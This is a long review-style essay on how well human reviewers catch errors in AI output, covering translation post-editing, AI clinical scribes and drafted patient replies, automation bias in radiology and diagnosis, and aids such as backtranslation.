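The museum visitors could read the translation but not the source. The clerk has the opposite problem, as did the English speakers whom Ki and colleagues asked to judge Spanish translations. Savoldi and colleagues point out that people trying to understand a foreign text typically can't read the source, while people trying to communicate may not be able to read the translation. These two groups can notice different things about a translation.

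| Problem | Clerk, who reads only the source | Recipient, who reads only the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy or garbled wording | Only if characters are visibly broken | Yes |
| Fluent wording with the wrong meaning | No | Only if it conflicts with something they know |
| Missing text | Only if the gap is large enough to see on the page | Rarely |
| Wrong number or date | Often, by comparing the digits | Only if they know the right one |
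| Source wording that is likely to cause errors | Yes, before translating | No |

The clerk is worse off in most respects, because someone who cannot read Spanish can hardly tell clumsy Spanish from good Spanish. But of the two, only the clerk can prevent errors by changing the English. In Popović's data, words with more than one meaning caused 24% of the errors that readers did not notice, more than any other identifiable cause. Spelling mistakes in the English caused another 4%. A clerk can look for both without knowing any Spanish.

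Many of Robertson and Díaz's participants knew that idioms and figurative language cause trouble in translation, but they often used them even when trying not to. For example, one participant wrote about "standing water", and the Farsi translation used the word for a person standing up. Simplifying a message could also change its tone, as when one participant kept shortening a request until it became an order.

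### What bilingual professionals miss

A reviewer who reads both languages would avoid these problems but would still miss errors. Professional translators often work as post-editors, comparing a machine translation with the source and correcting it. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Six professionals working without aids corrected only 44% of them.

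All six removed an out-of-place phrase, but only three restored a missing "not", and only one noticed that two numbers had been swapped. Three of the four garbled acronyms were not corrected by anyone. In an office letter, a missing "not" could reverse a statement about the right to appeal, and swapped numbers could lead to a wrong payment.

In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional English-to-Dutch translators working unaided did better, correcting 62.5% of the planted errors, which were negations, serious mistranslations and serious omissions. The choice of errors may explain the gap between the two studies, because the figure for Sarti and colleagues' editors rises to 61% without the four acronyms. Both groups were small, but the results suggest that a competent professional who can see the source text misses more than a third of serious errors.

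Both teams also gave translators versions with suspicious words highlighted. Correction rates rose to between 60% and 63% for Sarti and colleagues, and to between 84% and 91% for van Tellingen and colleagues. The second result overstates the benefit of automatic highlighting, because the software missed about a third of the planted errors and the researchers highlighted those by hand. Highlights did not help with the missing "not" in Sarti and colleagues' experiment, where between a third and a half of the translators with highlights restored the word.

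The correction rates suggest that the highlights helped the translators find errors they would otherwise have missed, though most of the translators did not think so. Professionals may therefore be poor judges of how much they overlook, which would make a reviewer's confidence weak evidence that a letter is free of errors.

Some professionals may also check less because they expect a translation to be right. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a study in which reviewers made no more changes to raw machine translations than to ones a post-editor had already corrected. One of the researchers suspected that the reviewers had assumed the translations were correct. If so, they were complacent even though they had everything they needed to check the translations. Another explanation is that the post-editors had not improved the translations much.

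These figures show that the office example overestimated its reviewer. That imaginary reviewer, who reads no Spanish, stopped eight of the 20 bad letters each week. A professional who caught between 44% and 62.5% of serious errors would stop about 9 to 12. If a real clerk flagged 58 letters but could judge meaning no better than the museum visitors without Spanish, the clerk would stop only about one bad letter, plus any with a wrong number or date that the clerk could see.

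Even the professional's figures may be too high for this office. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and 98% of the office's letters are sound, while both teams of researchers chose texts with many errors. A bilingual reviewer would still do much better than the clerk, but at least seven or eight bad letters would probably go out every week.

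## How many errors do reviewers catch in AI summaries, notes and drafted messages?

Someone reviewing an AI summary, meeting note or drafted reply can usually read it, unlike the clerk with the Spanish letters, but often lacks access to the source or the time to read it. Suppose the office also uses an AI tool to draft its English letters from case files. If a draft leaves out the deadline for an appeal, the translation will too, and even a bilingual reviewer who compared the two letters would find nothing wrong.

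### Invention, distortion and omission

An AI summary can add something that is not in the source (an invention), change the meaning of something that is (a distortion), or leave out something important (an omission). In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found invented follow-up appointments with specialists and a negative examination result reported as positive. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a note that left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

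Distortions in AI summaries can be subtle. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 AI summaries with the original scientific abstracts and found that the summaries had about twice the odds of stating a generalised conclusion. For example, a summary might turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients everywhere, with no wording that looks wrong.

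Omissions tend to be more common than inventions or incorrect details. Ontario's auditor general examined tests of 20 AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In two simulated consultations, nine of the scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The 31 doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18% and inventions in 11.5%. The omissions were usually less dangerous, though. The doctors thought that nine inventions and seven omissions could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

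People make these errors too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians. But a clinician has to read the record to write a summary, and so has some idea of what the summary leaves out, whereas someone who only reviews an AI summary may never have seen the record.

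### Why omissions are hard to find

A reviewer can sometimes catch an invented statement without the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial AI scribes that wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. Anyone who knew the consultation was by phone could see the error. To catch distortions and less obvious inventions, the reviewer can check the statement against the source, which is quicker if the tool links each sentence to the passage it came from.

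*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that when an AI tool searches a long patient record, any facts it misses are likely to go undetected, because an omission gives the reviewer no statement to look up. The paper acknowledges that no large study has measured how much harm this does, partly because it is hard to measure what a tool has missed.

A caseworker checking a two-page summary of a 300-page file might have 40 statements to look up, which would take two hours at three minutes each. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the caseworker would have to read the whole file, which would take ten hours at two minutes a page. Reading 30 pages at random would take only an hour, but if an important fact appears on just one page, there is a 10% chance that the sample includes it. Even after reading that page, the caseworker would still have to notice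 that the summary left the fact out.

AI checkers also have more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of prompting a language model to compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Given a sound note and a version with added or altered content, the model scored the flawed version lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

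Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. A person following the same procedure would have to read the entire source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Doctors and drafted replies

Biro and colleagues measured how many errors doctors catch in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, and showed them 18 messages from patients with an AI-drafted reply to each. The doctors could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

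- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-drafted messages that contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and at least 13 doctors missed each error. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each draft unedited. Only five addressed the error in the draft about a child, and only one doctor corrected all four errors.

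In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors nevertheless found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe must have sent an error. The doctors judged the tool by the errors they had noticed, as the clerk does with the translator.

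These doctors were much better placed than the clerk to catch errors because they could read the patient's message and had the training to recognise the signs of ketoacidosis. Their misses are better evidence of complacency than the clerk's, although the researchers also mention fatigue and confirmation bias. The study was small, with only four faulty drafts, and the doctors may have taken more care if real patients had been waiting for the replies. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

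Two of the errors were wrong or outdated details, and the other two were missing warnings. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught both kinds at similar rates, which suggests that people, unlike AI checkers, are not especially bad at noticing omissions. But the doctors had a short message on screen, and the symptoms in it could remind them what the reply should have said. Someone reading a summary of a long file usually gets no such reminder.

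### When the only source is someone's memory

Many notes describe a conversation that only the participants heard. In its *Transcribing trust* project, the Ada Lovelace Institute studied how British social workers use AI tools that record such conversations and write them up. *Scribe and prejudice?*, the resulting report, was published in February 2026 and is based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, covering 17 councils.

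In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described an AI record of a social worker's conversation that referred to suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned. The social worker noticed the passage and removed it before it reached the council's system. Other records contained the wrong names, or focused on the weather and someone's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

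Most of the people interviewed said the tools saved time. Some spent two minutes checking the output for glaring errors, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. The councils made social workers responsible for finding and correcting errors but gave them little guidance on how to do it. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) has since provided non-statutory guidance for England.

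None of the social workers said they were missing errors in their own work, but some worried about apparent AI errors in their colleagues' records. Some of those interviewed were probably missing errors too, unless the institute spoke only to careful reviewers. Nobody knows how many, because councils' evaluations have concentrated on time savings. Even a careful reader would miss some problems. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than a plain mistake. A reviewer who reads one note at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them.

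Unless someone keeps the recording and listens to it again, the social worker can check the note only against their own memory of the conversation, which fades. In Taylor and colleagues' study, doctors usually assessed a note on the day of the visit, but half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours afterwards and a quarter more than 21 hours afterwards. The researchers warn that this delay could have affected which errors the doctors found. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight will not notice that the note leaves it out.

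Memory is also incomplete to begin with. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI scribe for two weeks. The social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed during client interviews. So a reviewer who trusts only their memory when it disagrees with a note might delete something true.

The other person in the conversation can help catch errors, but only if they see the document. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients often spotted the errors. The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Claimants can correct the record of the interview but never see the summary. *The Home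 Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed.

A second reviewer who was not present for the conversation adds less. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland requires social workers to edit every AI note. Its service director said at the same event as Bruff that the council also relies on the social workers' managers to make sure that records are personal to the child and do not look AI-generated. A manager can judge this from the note alone but cannot tell whether the child really said what the note records, so in effect only the social worker checks the note's accuracy.

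### What editing shows

Software can record how much people change a draft, so studies of routine use often report the amount of editing. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the vendor supplied figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

These figures don't measure how accurate the drafts were or how well the doctors checked them. A doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is perfect or because they haven't read it, and may edit one heavily to correct errors or just to suit their own style. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave full marks to all 26 notes they assessed, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes. The family doctors gave scores as low as 1.8 out of 4 but changed only 8.3%. There were only three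 ear, nose and throat specialists, and the notes they edited were not necessarily the ones they scored, but they clearly weren't editing only for accuracy.

In Biro and colleagues' study, doctors who edited a draft did not always catch its errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unchanged, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether a doctor caught the error, because rewriting a greeting can change ten words, while restoring a missing "not" changes one.

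The evidence on drafted replies in everyday practice has the same limitation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* identified 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, some of them trials with real patients. In those trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Some felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors suggests that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

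Low use of AI drafts offers some protection, because a draft that a doctor discards can't mislead a patient. But the usage rate doesn't measure how many errors doctors miss in the drafts they send. A manager who sees the editing rate fall also can't tell whether the tool has improved or the doctors have stopped checking.

### Checking with the source at hand

Review can sometimes remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a misheard word that makes no sense in its sentence, which reviewers can easily spot. The result may therefore overstate how well review works for AI notes that read smoothly and leave things out.

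The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did much worse on omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, these doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, even with the patient's message in front of them. The two tasks were too different for these figures to show how much having the source helps.

*CARE* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, although it varied whether reviewers had automatic error flags rather than whether they had the source. Three clinicians reviewed AI medical summaries, some with possible omissions and inventions flagged and some without. They independently highlighted 52.2% of the omissions that the software flagged. Some of the flags may have been wrong, and the result is preliminary because only three clinicians took part.

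How many omissions people find also depends on how they search. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study worked from memory, took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the assessment form, and reported omissions in 18% of notes. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes already in use, applied a similarly strict standard and found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software searched for facts missing from 25 AI summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians independently reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

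Hospital stays produce longer records than clinic visits, so there is more to leave out. Even so, the gap between 18% and 96% is wide enough to suggest that people overlook many omissions until someone points them out.

The two clinicians often disagreed about what mattered. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates to be meaningful omissions, but only 71 were meaningful to both. A reviewer who found exactly those 71 would have a hit rate of 100% if an omission counted only when both clinicians confirmed it, and 50% if one was enough.

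## What do professionals do when decision support gives wrong advice?

Wrong advice should be easier to catch when the reviewer could have done the whole task alone. A radiologist who uses an AI tool, for example, has spent years learning to read scans without help, and sees the scan as well as the tool's output.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

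| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high.

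These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never read mammograms without a suggestion. A radiologist who would have got 60% right alone, for example, would have gained 20 points from the right suggestions and lost 40 from the wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

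In a later eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, they found a median of 39% of cancers, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. These misses are omission errors like those Skitka found in the flight simulation. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the 32-point drop measures harm directly because the same readers found most of these cancers unaided.

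### Is it the advice or the machine?

Doctors with access to a chatbot can decide case by case whether to look at its advice. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians could use ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary medical references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

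Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Those who had received the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others; after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. They also chose the right leading diagnosis less often. Since half of the recommendations they received were sound, the planted errors may have lowered their scores by about 28 points on the three affected cases, if both groups did equally well on the rest.

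All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source can mislead a doctor's reasoning, so the lower scores in the study by Qazi and colleagues may not reflect automation bias. A colleague's mistaken hunch or an inaccurate referral letter might have lowered scores just as much. The study compared flawed AI advice only with sound AI advice, so its results fit either explanation.

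Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a control group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague. If this group's scores fell as far as the AI group's, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If they fell less, the AI label would be causing some of the harm. The researchers would have to describe the colleague and the AI as equally accurate, because it is sensible to give more weight to a better adviser. A full trial would need five groups: one given no advice, and four given either right or wrong advice from either an AI or a colleague.

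| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | How much harm the wrong advice does |
| Wrong AI advice and the same advice from a colleague | How much harm the AI label adds |
| Right AI advice and the same advice from a colleague | How much benefit the AI label adds |

A baseline without advice would show how much harm wrong advice does, but it would not settle the dispute by itself, since both readings predict harm. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants, included such a baseline. Clinicians saw some patient descriptions with a correct recommendation, some with an incorrect one and some with none.

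Two other experiments varied the stated source of the advice and got different results. In one, described by Sánchez, physicians saw the same wrong advice attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which supports Zwaan and colleagues. In the other, *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. That doesn't prove bias, because clinicians may reasonably expect an algorithm to be better at this kind of forecast.

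The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If people are too impressed by machines, it may help to tell them how often the machine is wrong. If any confident wrong answer misleads them, they need a way to form their own answer before seeing it, or other evidence to compare it with. Even then, AI would make the problem worse, because a colleague offers an occasional opinion while a tool can offer one on every case.

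### Doctors who saw the results

The physicians in Pakistan did not learn whether their diagnoses were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether such feedback would help. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

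The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both types in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| | Given the drug: "high" patients | Given the drug: "low" patients | Rated effectiveness: "high" | Rated effectiveness: "low" | Correct rating |
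|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked equally for all (105 physicians) | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug did not work (118 physicians) | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the AI's error. They gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so on average about 19 of the 30 patients in that group would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the "low" group. This made the AI's prediction seem to come true. To detect the error, a physician had to compare only the patients who had taken the drug and notice that the same share recovered in both groups.

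The physicians had no such excuse in the second experiment, because about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did. They gave the drug to roughly 23 of the 30 "high" patients and saw about 16 of them get better. Only six or seven "high" patients went without it, so the physicians had few untreated patients for comparison. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when treatment and recovery are both frequent, they create an illusion that the treatment causes the recovery.

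In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither their ratings nor their attitudes toward AI in general significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

Trusting the classification at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and might have assumed that someone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that doctors in practice have much more information about their patients. The final ratings are harder to defend, because they were about what the physicians had just observed. However, the experiments don't show that AI caused the mistake. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier version that did not describe the classification as AI-based, so the AI label may matter no more here than Zwaan and colleagues would expect.

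The physicians at least saw an outcome for every patient, treated or not, unlike judges, who never learn what the defendants they detained would have done if released.

### Call screeners who overrode the score

Professionals sometimes catch wrong advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labeled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

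Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. The researchers could later calculate the score it should have displayed and compare the screeners' decisions with both. Their data covered 11,802 reports.

The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score appeared, even one more than 12 points too low. They had begun to investigate more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

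Investigations supported the screeners' judgement. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to their decisions. The need for a supervisor's approval to override a label may explain some of this, and so may caution, since ignoring a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit.

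In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Even with the right data, the model could still misjudge the child. Many of the mistakes were also small. Still, the study observed experienced staff making real decisions, which is an advantage over laboratory experiments.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well because they had access to other information. The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the data that the tool had garbled were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. But the radiologists also had the mammograms and the training, so neither guarantees a good result. The screeners may have done better because they still had to decide what to do about a score of 14, while a suggested BI-RADS category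 is already an answer. They also knew things from the call that the score did not reflect, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read.

Although the screeners made many good decisions, the fault was discovered only some time after the county introduced the tool. A screener who disagrees with a score on one report has no reason to conclude that the software is broken.

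### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when it comes from a reluctance to trust algorithms, often after seeing one make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasts even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm's were better, and knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the result.

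Researchers found that pretrial risk scores in American courts reduced the number of people in jail much less than officials had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the scores. Letting people correct a tool also lets them add their own errors. In one study, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

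De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks with answers people could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault, while most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting human behavior. Any forecaster makes visible mistakes, which may lead people to distrust it. If so, the clerk is unlikely to distrust the translator too much, since the clerk almost never sees it fail.

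The same person can follow bad advice and reject good advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists chose the wrong category about a fifth of the time even when the AI suggested the right one. If the percentages in the table apply to the set of 40 mammograms in which some suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists categorized about 62% correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have got 70% right.

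*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians who had access to it missed an opportunity to do better. The researchers suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

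### Are two heads better than one?

An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an AI system usually hopes each will catch the other's mistakes. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

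On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The meta-analysis cites a set of experiments with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, also know when to trust their own judgement. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

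The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and their results varied greatly. Most involved choosing between fixed options. For creative tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero. On average, neither explanations of the AI's answer nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference.

The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, is a later and much larger success. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would suggest that the readers had missed something, were no more common.

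MASAI shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, consistent with the average Vaccaro and colleagues found. It does not show that radiologists with AI did better than AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most in tasks like this, where it points to a spot on an image that the doctor can quickly inspect. Checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis would explain why GPT-4 helped Goh and colleagues' physicians so little.

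### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Reviewers are increasingly likely to be less accurate than the AI they review. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to Park (2026) in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*. On emergency department cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

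Hospitals normally send cases as hard as these to specialists, so a hospital's own reviewer would do better than 36%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. But there is not much doubt that AI tends to diagnose better than doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency department cases.

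Suppose a doctor as accurate as the physicians diagnoses each case before reviewing the system's diagnosis, and the doctor and the system make mistakes independently. Out of every 100 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the doctor right | 6 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

On the very hard cases, a doctor who always chose their own diagnosis over the AI's would correct six errors and introduce 53. A doctor who always knew which diagnosis to trust would raise accuracy from 83% to at most 89%. The true limit is probably lower, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too.

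The doctor would help only by being very selective about when to overrule the AI. Even a doctor who corrected all six of the AI's errors would make the results worse overall by also overruling it in more than about one in nine of the 53 cases where only the AI was right. For the emergency cases, the limit is a little over one in five. The experiments with radiologists and hotel reviews give no evidence that people who are less accurate than an AI can be this selective.

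A reviewer can still add information that the AI lacks. The system's 83% figure depends on the case file being correct, but someone may attach the wrong test results or leave out what the patient said in the corridor. The Allegheny screeners were useful because they could see data that had not reached the model properly. They only had to notice that a score made no sense for a particular family, which did not require them to predict risk better than the model.

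A less accurate reviewer can also do less damage by flagging a doubtful output than by replacing it. If a doctor who disagrees with the AI orders another test or asks a specialist, a needless objection takes time and money but does not turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. The 53 cases would then need 53 second opinions, which may be too many to afford, but a doctor could seek them only when a mistake would be dangerous.

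The office faces the same choice. A translator charges £1,160 a week to read the 58 flagged letters, so the office might try to save money by asking a colleague with school Spanish to rewrite them instead. If the colleague fixed all eight bad letters but introduced a serious error into one in five of the 50 sound ones, the office would send out ten bad letters instead of eight.

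## Which aids help a reviewer who cannot check the output directly?

Some aids turn the translation back into English so that a clerk who reads no Spanish can compare two English texts. Others assess the translation, for example with a quality score or highlighted errors. Ki and colleagues tested two aids of each kind in their experiment on sharing Spanish translations.

### Four aids compared

Each of the 73 participants judged 20 translations, half of them unsafe to share. They decided once without help and again with one of four aids, which the researchers assigned at random:

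- highlights on suspicious words in the Spanish, coloured by severity
- a short explanation in English of how good the translation was, written by a language model
- a backtranslation, in which Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English
- a table of questions about the English original, each answered once from the original and once from the backtranslation, with colours showing whether the answers matched

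| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 7.8% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 7.2% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 10.0% |

Ki and colleagues call the last column over-reliance. It includes people who rejected a good translation after seeing the aid and leaves out people who approved a bad one both before and after seeing the aid, so it doesn't measure how often people accepted wrong output.

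Backtranslation produced the larger gain, but the people who received the table had the higher final score because they had been more accurate from the start. The difference between the two final scores could be due to chance, as could the gain from highlights. Some participants complained that the highlights marked words they couldn't read.

Bad translations remained harder to judge than good ones. The next table gives the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d′, the measure of sensitivity. The top row covers all four groups when they decided without help.

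| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 26.7% | 0.64 |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 24.7% | 0.80 |
| AI explanation | 68.1% | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| Backtranslation | 62.2% | 19.5% | 1.17 |
| Question-and-answer table | 68.7% | 15.2% | 1.52 |

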